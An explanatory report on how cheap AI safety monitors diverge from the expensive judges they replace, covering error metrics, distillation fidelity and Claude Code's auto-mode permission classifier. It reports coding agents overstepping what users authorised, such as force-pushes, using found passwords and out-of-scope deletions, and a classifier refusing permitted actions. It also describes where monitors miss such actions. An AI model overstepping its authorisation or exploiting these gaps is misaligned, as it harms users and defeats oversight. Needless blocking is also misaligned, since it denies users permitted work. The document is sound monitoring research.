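# Where cheap AI safety monitors diverge from the expensive judges they replace

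## What cheap monitors are and how they are built

An AI safety monitor is a system that checks exchanges between people and an AI model for signs of harm, such as a request for help with a biological weapon or an attempt by the model to break into someone's computer. The expensive judges are human experts and frontier models (the most capable models of the day) reasoning at length. Developers trust these reviewers most and treat their verdicts as the standard, but no developer can afford to send them everything, so cheap monitors judge most exchanges. These monitors are small classifiers, quick calls to a language model, and simple formulas applied to the internal state of the monitored model.

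A cheap monitor will make some errors that its judge would not. If those errors are spread evenly across all traffic, a developer can measure them and allow for them. It is worse if they are concentrated in inputs that are rare, high-stakes or adversarial (written to get past the monitor), because those are the inputs that monitoring is for. The quantity to watch is excess error, which is the monitor's error rate on a class of inputs minus the judge's. The way developers build monitors can introduce excess error in several places.

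### Why developers ration review

Checking every interaction with a second model as capable as the first could double the cost of running the service, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026). A smaller checker is cheaper, but it still adds about 25% to the cost when Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, filters the traffic of the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues).

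Careful review costs far more than filtering. In 2026 METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, used AI to analyse about 1,300 transcripts from agents (models that act through software tools) that had taken part in a break-in, along with the agents' large message board. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) puts the cost of model access at roughly $400,000, which is about $300 per transcript, including the message board. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the words and word-pieces that language models process), so ordinary chats would cost much less to review, but a large service handles a great many of them.

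### The monitors and their judges

A distilled classifier is a smaller model that developers train to reproduce the verdicts or scores of a larger one. It reads the text of the exchange and runs its own computation on every token.

A probe is a very small classifier that takes a language model's activations as input instead of text. Activations are the long lists of numbers that each layer produces as the model processes each token, and they carry the results of the model's processing so far. The model computes them anyway, so the only extra work is the probe's own arithmetic.

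The remaining kind is a small or fast language model that receives a written policy and returns a verdict in one short call. A larger model can also be used if the call is short enough. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Claude assesses the conversation it has just taken part in. The conversation is still in the model's working memory, so each assessment requires only a brief instruction and a few tokens of output.

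Human experts who act as judges mostly see small, selected sets. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that specialists in biology and cybersecurity validated the test cases for the company's monitors, and that people review some accounts that cross a risk threshold. Frontier models acting as judges can label far more. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI* reports that OpenAI's Safety Reasoner, a model trained to apply written policies, lets the company change a policy faster than it could retrain a classifier, but needs more computing and time than a classifier does.

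Whether a model counts as cheap or expensive depends on its role. For example, a classifier built from a small Claude model is the expensive reviewer when a probe runs before it, but the cheap monitor when a frontier model supplies its labels.

### From the judge's labels to a working monitor

Developers first need inputs, and because harmful exchanges are scarce in ordinary traffic, they have them written to order. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues used about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half seeking information about biological weapons and half harmless. Claude models wrote all of them from a "constitution", a document setting out permitted and restricted content. Some prompts were then put into other languages, ciphers or known jailbreak templates (a jailbreak is a prompt designed to get round a model's safeguards). Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time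 Detection of Cyber Misuse*, used more varied material for a probe on Reflection AI's model Beam. Of the 52,387 training conversations, a little over half came from deployment and the rest from automated attacks and outside vendors.

Synthetic text has its own weakness, which is that particular words can reveal the label. When McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, asked GPT-4o for examples of high-stakes and low-stakes messages, its first attempts had this problem. A monitor trained on them would have learned to recognize those words rather than the stakes. The team split the generation into stages and discarded samples that a simple classifier based on word counts could label correctly.

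Next, the judge labels the inputs. In Alfano and colleagues' procedure, a language model splits each conversation into chunks, each a distinct request, action or explanation. It then works through a fixed graph of policy questions about each chunk over several calls. When an answer is uncertain, it asks a more specific question or follows both branches, and the chunk gets a label only if every reachable end point agrees. This produced just over a million labelled training chunks, about 234,000 of them harmful. Chunks on which the branches disagreed were excluded from both the training objective and the evaluation. McKenzie and colleagues similarly dropped every sample that GPT-4o placed in the middle of a ten-point scale or scored with low confidence, and they checked part of the remainder by hand. These exclusions keep the labels clean, but the published scores then omit the cases the judge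 found doubtful, on which a cheap monitor would probably do worst.

Labels can be hard (harmful or harmless) or soft (the judge's score, say 0.7). Soft labels carry more information in principle, since they record how close a case was, but Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that a probe did about equally well with either.

Fitting the monitor means adjusting its internal numbers until its scores match the labels. The usual measure of mismatch is cross-entropy. For a label y and a score p it is

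−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)],

which is small when the two agree and grows steeply when the monitor is confident and wrong.

The last step is to choose a threshold, the score above which the monitor flags an input. Developers generally decide what share of harmless inputs they are willing to flag, run the monitor on a sample of harmless inputs, and set the threshold so that only that share scores above it. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues set several of their classifiers to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Alfano and colleagues aimed to flag 1% or 5% of benign agent sessions.

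The chosen rate holds only for traffic like that in the collection. At the 5% setting, Alfano and colleagues' probe flagged 0.56% of benign sessions in a separate set of ordinary coding work, but 19% of the benign sessions supplied by Gray Swan, a security-testing vendor (standard error nearly nine percentage points). A distribution shift is a difference of this kind between the inputs a monitor was tuned on and those it receives in use.

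### What a probe reads, and what it costs

The simplest probe is linear. Its score for a token is

p = σ(w · h + b).

Here h is the list of activations at that token and w is a list of learned weights of the same length. The probe multiplies the two lists entry by entry, sums the products and adds a constant b. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. Geometrically, w is a direction in the space of possible activations, and the score measures how far h lies along it. If the activations don't represent that a request is dangerous, the probe may have nothing to detect.

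The probe in *Constitutional Classifiers++* uses the activations of every layer, joined end to end. Other probes are more elaborate, such as the one on Beam, which uses a single layer but has about 350,000 parameters and a running memory of earlier tokens.

Scoring each token separately makes training harder because the label usually covers the whole exchange. If two exchanges open with the same harmless paragraph and only one turns harmful later, plain cross-entropy would push the score towards 0.5 throughout that paragraph. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues avoid this by weighting each token's loss in proportion to e^(z/τ), where z is the probe's raw score averaged over 16 tokens and τ is a constant. Tokens with low scores then add little to the loss, while a high score anywhere in a harmless exchange is penalized heavily.

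The cost is easy to work out. Each weight needs one multiplication and one addition, so a probe on L layers of width d takes 2Ld operations per token. For Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model with 27 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), Cunningham, Wei and colleagues give L = 46 and d = 4,096:

2 × 46 × 4,096 = 376,832, or about 377 thousand operations.

A separate language model with N parameters needs about 2N operations per token, so a 4-billion-parameter classifier needs about 8 billion. The probe needs about 21,000 times fewer. The 27-billion-parameter model being monitored needs about 54 billion, so the classifier adds about 15% to the work and the probe adds less than a thousandth of one percent. McKenzie and colleagues, whose probes use only one layer, put the gap between probes and language-model monitors at a factor of around a million.

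The number of operations does not capture all of a probe's overhead, however. Alfano and colleagues ran their probe on a live server with 64 simultaneous users, holding back each token until its score arrived. Output fell by 4.8%, and the median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Giving the probe its own graphics processor cut the loss of output to 0.6% but raised the number of processors from four to five.

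### Counting the errors

Four terms describe how a monitor performs at a given threshold. The counts below are invented, for a service with a million exchanges.

| | Truly harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 800 | 999 | 1,799 |
| Not flagged | 200 | 998,001 | 998,201 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Prevalence is the share of all traffic that is truly harmful, here 0.1%. Recall is the share of harmful cases that the monitor flags, here 80%, so it misses the other 200. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags, here also 0.1%. Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false-positive rate.

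Even at this low false-positive rate, more than half of the flags are false, because harmless exchanges far outnumber harmful ones. If prevalence were ten times lower and the monitor's error rates stayed the same, only about one flag in fourteen would be correct. Overall accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is nearly useless here, because a monitor that never flagged anything would score 99.9%, higher than this monitor's 99.88%.

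### How AUROC hides poor recall

Researchers commonly use AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to summarize a monitor's performance in a single number that does not depend on the threshold. The curve plots recall against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful input scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect monitor gets 1.

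Production systems, however, use only a small part of that curve. False-positive rates up to 1% take up one hundredth of the graph's width, so performance in that range can change the AUROC by at most 0.01. A monitor that scores one harmless input in a hundred above every harmful one, and ranks the rest perfectly, has an AUROC of 0.99. But it catches no harmful inputs when its threshold is set to flag 0.1% of harmless traffic.

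Real monitors show a less extreme version of the same effect. The best probe tested by McKenzie and colleagues had a mean AUROC above 0.95 on the development datasets. On the test datasets, at a 1% false-positive rate, it caught 43% of high-stakes cases, and the best language-model monitor caught 55%. Monitors can also rank differently by AUROC than they do at low false-positive rates. On a test of single cybersecurity requests, Alfano and colleagues' probe had the highest AUROC, 0.962 against 0.948 to 0.957 for three prompted language models, but all three did better than the probe below a 10% false-positive rate. The gaps are small, and some are within sampling error, but a developer who chose by AUROC alone would have picked the monitor that was weaker at the false-positive rates that matter most.

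Two adjusted measures deal with part of this. Alfano and colleagues use a partial AUROC. With A for the area under the curve up to a false-positive rate of α = 0.1, it is

½ × [1 + (A − α²/2) / (α − α²/2)],

which again runs from 0.5 for chance to 1 for perfection. The imaginary monitor above would still get about 0.95. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues instead plot the false-positive rate on a logarithmic scale from 0.1% to 10%, so that the stretch below 1% fills half the graph. On that measure the imaginary monitor drops to 0.5 out of a possible 1, which seems a fairer description of it. Neither measure reveals what a monitor has latched on to. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) warns that a detector with an area of .998 need not be identifying malicious content at all.

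### Cascades and present use

A cascade is a system in which a cheap first stage scores every input and selects some for a more expensive second stage to examine. The system uses the second stage's verdict for those inputs and the first stage's verdict for the rest.

The average cost per input is the first stage's cost plus f times the second's, where f is the fraction of inputs passed on. In one of Anthropic's cascades, the first stage cost a third as much as the second and passed on about a tenth of traffic. The cascade therefore cost 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times as much as running the second stage on everything, and the first stage accounted for about 77% of that. Putting a probe in front removes most of the first stage's cost, which explains much of the interest in probes.

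Developers now use all these parts. Kramár and colleagues report that Google uses probes to detect cyber misuse in user-facing versions of Gemini. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes classifiers that screen biology and cybersecurity requests, which the company knows will block some benign ones. Anthropic has also run self-assessment since June 2026. In OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, fast topical classifiers pass conversations about biology or cybersecurity to a reasoning monitor. The two larger models also have activation classifiers that can pause an answer midway for a separate check of whether it is harmful. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a longer chain for the company's internal traffic, which starts with activation probes and continues through a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation before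 reaching people.

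## Agreeing with the judge and being right

A cheap monitor's fidelity is the share of inputs on which it agrees with the expensive judge whose verdicts it was trained on. A developer can measure this easily. Accuracy is harder to measure because each input also needs a correct label from a source other than the monitor or the judge. A monitor that copies a good judge will usually do well on both measures, but it can fail completely on a small class of inputs while its fidelity stays close to 100%.

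### Three labels for each input

If the only possible verdicts are harmful and harmless, each input falls into one of four groups. The letters below stand for shares of all inputs.

| | Judge right | Judge wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor right | a | c |
| Monitor wrong | b | d |

Fidelity is a + d, because two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question must be the same answer. The monitor's error rate is b + d and the judge's is c + d. The monitor's excess error is therefore

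(b + d) − (c + d) = b − c.

The inputs that the monitor and the judge both get wrong, d, raise fidelity and lower both accuracies, but they cancel in the subtraction and so don't affect excess error. Makers of medical tests face a similar problem. The FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) points out that two tests can agree well even though both are poor at detecting the disease. When a maker compares a new test with something less than a trusted standard, it recommends reporting the result as "percent agreement" instead of sensitivity, the medical name for recall. By that rule, a developer who scores a monitor only against a fallible judge has measured how well the two agree but doesn't know the monitor's recall.

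Because d drops out, a developer needs truth labels only for the disagreements to find out whether the monitor or the judge is more accurate. *Launch and Iterate* (Cormier, Milani Fard et al., 2016) describes how engineers use this when they replace one version of a classifier with the next. They run both versions on a very large unlabelled collection and label only the inputs on which the two differ. The new version must be right on at least nine of 10 such inputs, or 527 of 1,000, for the improvement to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Measuring the monitor's own error rate also requires labelling inputs on which monitor and judge agree, because the errors in d are among them.

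### What overall agreement guarantees

Let D be the disagreement rate, b + c, which is one minus fidelity. Neither b nor c can be negative, so

|monitor's error rate − judge's error rate| = |b − c| ≤ b + c = D.

The error rates of a monitor and its judge differ by at most the rate at which the two disagree. A monitor that agrees with its judge on 99% of inputs therefore has an overall error rate within one percentage point of the judge's. This limit also holds when there are more than two possible verdicts, such as several categories of harm, because the monitor and judge must disagree whenever exactly one of them is right.

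However, similar error rates do not imply close agreement. Cormier and colleagues give the example of two classifiers with accuracies of 90% and 91%. They differ on 1% of inputs if the better one corrects some of the other's errors and otherwise gives the same answers, but on 19% if their errors fall on entirely different inputs.

D is an average over all traffic, which is a problem for safety. Suppose a million inputs include 100 dangerous ones, and the judge classifies every input correctly. If the monitor misses all 100 dangerous inputs and matches the judge on the rest, it agrees with the judge on 999,900 inputs, or 99.99%. Its error rate is 0.01% and the judge's is zero, so the inequality holds with equality even though the monitor is useless for catching dangerous inputs.

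More generally, the disagreements within a class can't outnumber the disagreements in all traffic. If the class makes up a share π of the traffic, then

disagreement rate within the class ≤ D / π.

In the example, D and π are both 0.0001, so the limit is 1, meaning the monitor could miss all 100 dangerous inputs. Overall fidelity would have to reach 99.9995% to guarantee by itself that the monitor missed no more than five of them. Random sampling is little help in checking that figure, because a sample of 10,000 inputs would contain one dangerous input on average.

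The inequality becomes informative again when a developer applies it only to dangerous inputs, using the two error rates and the disagreement rate measured on those inputs. The FDA recommends a similar split, with agreement reported separately for cases that are positive on the comparison test and cases that are negative, because the overall figure can mislead. In the example, the monitor agrees with the judge on 0% of the judge's positives and 100% of its negatives.

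### Three meanings of "concentrated"

The claim that a monitor's errors concentrate in dangerous inputs could mean that the monitor and judge disagree at a higher rate on those inputs, that a large share of all their disagreements falls there, or that the monitor's excess error is higher there. The invented figures below, again for a million inputs, show how much these measures can differ.

| | Everyday requests | Ambiguous insults | Weapons requests |
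|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 997,900 | 2,000 | 100 |
| Disagreements | 1,380 | 600 | 20 |
| Only the monitor wrong | 780 | 300 | 20 |
| Only the judge wrong | 600 | 300 | 0 |
| Disagreement rate | 0.14% | 30% | 20% |
| Share of all disagreements | 69% | 30% | 1% |
| Excess error (percentage points) | 0.02 | 0 | 20 |

Everyday requests account for most of the disagreements because they make up nearly all the traffic. Ambiguous insults have the highest disagreement rate, but the monitor and the judge are each right in half of those disagreements, so replacing the judge doesn't reduce accuracy on them. Weapons requests account for only 1% of disagreements, but the monitor lets through 20 in every 100 that the judge would have caught.

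Excess error is the right measure here because it shows what a developer loses by replacing the judge with the monitor. The share of disagreements mostly reflects how common a class is. A reviewer who drew 100 of the disagreements above at random would expect to see one weapons request, and might conclude that the monitor handled such requests well. The disagreement rate is a better measure, but it counts the judge's mistakes as the monitor's errors.

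The main objection to excess error is that measuring it requires truth labels, which are hardest to get for dangerous inputs. The disagreement rate within a class needs no truth labels, and it is still useful as a screen because excess error can't exceed it. If the monitor and judge disagree on 0.5% of weapons requests, the monitor's excess error there is at most 0.5 percentage points. If the disagreement rate is high, excess error may or may not be high too, and finding out requires checking whether the monitor or the judge was right in the cases where they disagreed.

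Excess error can also hide differences that cancel out. If a class contains both harmful and harmless inputs, a monitor might miss 50 more harmful ones than the judge and wrongly flag 50 fewer harmless ones, for an excess error of zero. Misses and false positives therefore need separate figures, and a developer has to read them together because moving the threshold reduces one and increases the other. Excess error also doesn't account for how serious a mistake is. In the table, everyday requests contribute 180 extra errors and weapons requests contribute 20, so the case for prioritizing weapons requests depends on how much worse it is to miss one.

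### How closely students copy their teachers

In distillation research, the judge is the teacher and the monitor is the student. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) tested the common assumption that the student learns to reproduce the teacher's behaviour, mostly using image classifiers. Some of their students had the same architecture as the teacher, so a perfect copy was possible in principle. On handwritten digits, the student agreed with the teacher on more than 99% of new images once it had enough training examples. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 categories, agreement stayed below 80% even with the largest training set they tried.

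The students also failed to match the teacher on their training images. In one experiment, a student agreed with its teacher on 79% of these images after 300 passes through the data, and on 83.3% after 5,000. The student was as large as the teacher, so it had enough capacity to match it. When the student's weights started a little over a third of the way from random values to the teacher's, agreement rose to nearly 100%, which shows that ordinary training had settled on a worse solution than the student could reach.

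Imperfect copying did not always hurt accuracy. With a small training set, the CIFAR-100 student was more accurate than its teacher, which would have been impossible if it had copied the teacher faithfully. Some of the agreement between student and teacher also did not come from copying. A 95% accurate classifier and a 75% accurate one must agree on at least 70% of inputs, even if neither was trained on the other. Stanton and colleagues checked for this by training other students on a different teacher, and these often agreed with the original teacher almost as much as its own students did.

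Classifiers have many more ways to disagree when choosing among 100 categories than when choosing between harmful and harmless, so we shouldn't assume these percentages apply to safety monitors. However, the team also found low fidelity when they distilled classifiers that label the sentiment of film reviews, a task closer to a monitor's.

Language models show a similar gap between copying and being right. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) reports tests of distilled models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on 19 reasoning and instruction-following tasks. Distillation improved the smallest models' average performance by up to 10%, and on one set of arithmetic problems agreement with a 14-billion-parameter teacher reached 94.5%. But students that agreed more with their teachers were not reliably better. The correlation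 was significantly negative on two of the six mathematical tasks and not significant on the other four. Students whose written reasoning resembled the teacher's were also no more accurate. So an explanation in the judge's style is weak evidence that a distilled monitor's verdict is sound.

It matters which of a teacher's answers a student copies, as well as how many. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, trained more than 4,000 models on images, audio and text. They compared each student with models trained without the teacher, measuring agreement separately on inputs the teacher got right and inputs it got wrong. Often the teacher made little difference. When the difference was substantial, agreement rose more on the teacher's mistakes than on its correct answers. In one image experiment, agreement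 on mistakes rose by about 12 percentage points, far more than on correct answers.

Part of this asymmetry may reflect room for improvement, since separately trained models already agree on most of the inputs that a good teacher gets right. But if a monitor has only two possible verdicts, copying the judge's mistake raises fidelity and lowers accuracy, because the input moves from group c, where only the monitor is right, to group d, where both are wrong.

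Distillation can still reduce a student's errors overall, because a good teacher makes few mistakes to copy. *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026), which studied classifiers for the sprays of particles from high-energy collisions, found that students inherited some of their teachers' mistakes but that distillation removed many more mistakes than it added.

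Average agreement can also hide where the student differs from the teacher. Mohammadshahi and Ioannou (2024), in *What's Left After Distillation?*, found statistically significant shifts in accuracy in up to 41% of image classes, sometimes with little change in overall accuracy. Lamb, Brunel and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Knowledge Distillation*, found that a student can agree with its teacher on an image but disagree on a slight variant of it. In one case, both classified a handwritten digit as a 3, but after a very small change to the image, the student classified it as an 8 while the teacher still classified it as a 3.

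### Small guards tested against independent labels

*A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues, August 2026) raises these questions for safety monitors meant to run on an ordinary processor. The teacher was Llama Guard 3 8B, an open safety classifier with 8 billion parameters, which labelled about 97,000 prompts from 24 public datasets. The students ranged from a 0.5-billion-parameter language model, 16 times smaller than the teacher, to networks about 2,000 times smaller. The study also included a simple baseline built on counts of words and letter sequences.

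The team then scored teachers and students on 6,361 prompts, using labels from the source benchmarks. These labels did not come from a teacher, so the scores measure accuracy rather than fidelity to the teacher. The prompts included 3,000 with adversarial phrasing and 600 harmless ones, many chosen because they looked harmful.

The main score is macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for seven categories of harm. F1 combines recall with precision (the share of flags that are correct). The average is unweighted, so a rare category counts as much as a common one.

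| Model | Parameters | Macro-F1, adversarial prompts | Macro-F1, standard prompts | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (teacher) | 8 billion | 0.588 | 0.556 | 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5 billion | 0.568 | 0.503 | 3.8% |
| DistilBERT | 66 million | 0.618 | 0.500 | 10.3% |
| MiniLM | 22 million | 0.596 | 0.499 | 20.7% |
| TextCNN | about 4 million | 0.502 | 0.451 | 20.8% |
| BiLSTM | about 4 million | 0.477 | 0.439 | 20.3% |

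The three larger students matched the teacher to within sampling error on adversarial prompts but trailed it by about 0.05 on standard prompts. If small students always failed on hard inputs, the gap should have been wider on the adversarial prompts, so this result is a counterexample to that general claim. It does not support the claim in the paper's summary that students up to 2,000 times smaller match the teacher, because the two 4-million-parameter networks fell clearly short.

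DistilBERT and MiniLM flagged two to four times as many harmless prompts as the teacher. The adversarial set contains no harmless prompts, so flagging too readily barely lowers a monitor's score on it. Only the Qwen student matched the teacher without raising more false alarms. It wrongly flagged 23 of the 600 harmless prompts and the teacher flagged 29, a difference well within sampling error.

Cruz Filho and colleagues also report the models' decisions to block or pass prompts. Of 5,761 harmful prompts, the teacher missed 1,520 and the Qwen student missed 1,683, so the student's excess error was 163 prompts, or 2.8 percentage points. The paper does not report how often the two models agreed, and fidelity on harmful prompts could be anywhere from 44% to 97%. At the low end, the models never missed the same prompt and disagreed on 3,203. At the high end, the student missed every prompt the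 teacher missed plus 163 more, and they disagreed only on those 163.

Low excess error is not enough, as the harmful-advice category shows. The teacher and students recognized only about 14% of harmful-advice prompts as harmful advice, and mostly passed the rest as safe or flagged them as illicit acts. When a student passes one of these prompts as safe, sending it to the teacher may not help, because the teacher has the same weakness.

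Standard training minimizes the average mismatch with the teacher's labels. Rare categories contribute little to that average, so the team gave them extra weight. When they trained one of the smallest students without this weighting, its recall on harmful prompts fell from 49% to 26%, and its F1 for self-harm, the scarcest category in the training data, fell from 0.57 to 0.20. This was a single training run, but the drop is too large to be explained by sampling error.

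The study's results may not carry over to expensive judges, mainly because the teacher is itself the kind of model that developers use as a cheap monitor. It missed 26% of the harmful prompts. A frontier model reasoning at length might catch many of those, in which case the same students would have a much larger excess error. The adversarial prompts also came from a fixed public benchmark, and nobody adapted them to the students. The team did not check the benchmark labels against human judgement.

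## Which judge sets the standard

Excess error is the monitor's error rate minus the judge's, so it depends on the judge as much as on the monitor. "The expensive judge" can mean a careful expert, an ordinary reviewer with dozens of requests to get through, or a frontier model. The same monitor can look poor compared with one and excellent compared with another. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is a useful case because tests have compared its monitor with several standards.

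### How auto mode replaces the user's approval

Claude Code originally asked the user before it ran a command or changed a file. Users accepted 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. In March 2026 Anthropic described an alternative called auto mode, in which a classifier approves or blocks actions in the user's place.

Reading, searching and editing files inside the project are always allowed, without going to the classifier. Edits are included because users can review them later through version control. Everything else, such as shell commands and web requests, goes to the classifier, which in March was Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a written policy. The model first gives a one-word verdict, under an instruction to lean towards blocking. If that verdict is to block, it reviews the same input again, this time reasoning before it decides.

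The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't use them to get a command approved. It also removes tool output, which may contain text planted by an attacker. As a result, the classifier sometimes lacks relevant facts. For example, if the user never named a particular computing job, the classifier can't determine whether the agent found that job in a list or made it up.

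### Careful employees as the standard

Anthropic tested the classifier on ordinary commands from its employees' sessions, on real "overeager" actions, and on synthetic attempts to leak data. An action is overeager when the agent is trying to help but goes beyond what the user authorized, for example by using a password it found.

| | Harmless calls blocked (10,000 real) | Overeager actions missed (52 real) | Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic) |
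|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

If the 17% means nine of 52 cases, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%. The 17% may instead be an average over several runs, since 6.6% of 52 is not a whole number. Averaging would reduce the effect of variation in the classifier's verdicts, but 52 cases would still be a small sample.

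The standard in this test is the judgment of people who noticed the dangerous action. The 52 actions come from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. Where an employee refused, the human judge is right by definition, so the classifier could at best have tied. The set excludes dangerous actions that nobody noticed, so the classifier's miss rate on those is unknown.

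In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but was wrong about what the user had agreed to. A user who asks the agent to clean up a pull request (a proposed set of changes to shared code) has not agreed to a force-push, which overwrites existing history. The classifier sometimes treated such a request as permission, or treated approval of one action as approval of a similar later one. About ten of the 17 percentage points come from the second stage, which released actions that the first stage had flagged. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

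Anthropic judges the 17% figure by what auto mode replaces. It considers auto mode a large improvement for users who had switched off all checks, but "arguably a regression" for users who examine every action carefully.

### Reference answers that hold more than the request

Two academic teams set a stricter standard. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 deliberately ambiguous requests to cancel jobs, restart services, and delete files or code branches. For each request, a reference answer listed the targets the agent could touch, and Claude Opus judged every action against it. Opus agreed with a human labeller on 44 of 50 sampled actions. The classifier missed 64 of the 91 unauthorized actions it examined, or 70%, and blocked 22 of the 69 authorized ones. File edits skip the classifier, and when they are included, 81% of unauthorized actions went through.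 Ji and colleagues caution that these rates are not comparable with the 17%, because the requests deliberately place permitted and forbidden targets side by side.

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, ran the same requests in newer versions of Claude Code and in two other coding agents, Codex and Qwen Code. Claude Code's classifier approved 13 of 24 out-of-scope actions, Codex's approved 78 of 84, and Qwen Code's approved 28 of 35. The team then checked whether the classifiers could have known the rules these actions broke. For 132 of the 143 actions, the rules appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the tools had returned. For example, the reference answer might allow the agent to delete only the user's own files when the request had not mentioned ownership.

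Once the team wrote the missing rules into the requests, miss rates on the same recorded actions fell from 67–92% to 8–26%, and Claude Code's false blocks fell from 42% to 2%. Most of the original gap between monitor and judge therefore came from missing information. Using a stronger model did not close the gap. Codex's misses rose from 77 to 82 and Qwen Code's from 25 to 26. Claude Code's misses fell from ten to one, but only because the stronger model refused to answer every second-stage question and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 authorized actions, the same model change raised false blocks from 23 to 134.

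A user who knows which files are hers would probably do well on these cases, while an outside expert with only the transcript might do little better than the classifier. Some errors remained even with the added rules. In one run, Codex's classifier rated 30 out-of-scope actions as poorly authorized but only moderately risky, and approved 16 of them.

Sets this small also leave room for chance. In three rounds on the same 24 actions, Claude Code's classifier missed 13, ten and 16.

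### Ordinary reviewers as the standard

In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* compared the classifier with a different group of people, 1,053 paid testers. A research vendor recruited them to work on code in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous commands never ran. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour.

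They blocked 143 of the commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports how often only one of them was right, so the rest of the table can be calculated.

| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Every command was dangerous, so blocking was always correct. The classifier's excess error is (6 − 800) / 1,053, or about −75 percentage points, but its fidelity to the testers is (137 + 110) / 1,053, or 23%. A developer who chose monitors by their agreement with the testers would have rejected the classifier. The testers would also have added little as a second check, since they caught only six of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed. Together, they would have caught 89.6% of the commands.

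Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue within a session can't be the main reason testers blocked so few overall, though, because they approved about five in six even early on.

The setting probably widened the gap. The testers were not working on their own projects, so a bad approval had no consequences for them. Each saw only one planted command, so the decline comes from comparing testers who saw it early with testers who saw it late, and people who get through 50 requests may be quicker to click in general. The commands were also clearly dangerous, whereas most of the classifier's misses in March involved questions of consent. Anthropic gives no figures from this study for harmless commands, and any reviewer can catch more dangerous commands by blocking more commands overall.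 The company was also testing its own product, a week before making it the default.

Evidence from real work shows the same pattern, less dramatically. Claude Code's users now approve 97% of permission requests. Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't by itself show carelessness, but the same users reject 39% of Claude's plans, which suggests that they read plans more closely. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and their comments on specific lines fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same repositories fell over the period, so a general loosening of standards is unlikely to be the cause. Well-founded trust in the agents could still explain part of the rise.

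Reviewers often lack information as well as attention. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 incident reports and found that user review contributed to the incident in 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had approved everything automatically, and in 31 the request showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. A request to run a setup script, for example, looks routine whatever the script contains.

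*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) notes that experienced Claude Code users approve automatically more often but also interrupt the agent more often. Experience therefore does not simply make people careless. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or delivery pressure rather than preference. A monitor trained on users' past approvals could therefore learn the habit. Asking people to check more may not help either. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that sending more cases to a tiring reviewer can be less safe, though it models the reviewer and did not test people.

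Anthropic has also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions that its safety systems flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. Users chose their own mode and a model graded the harm, so the classifier may not explain the whole difference.

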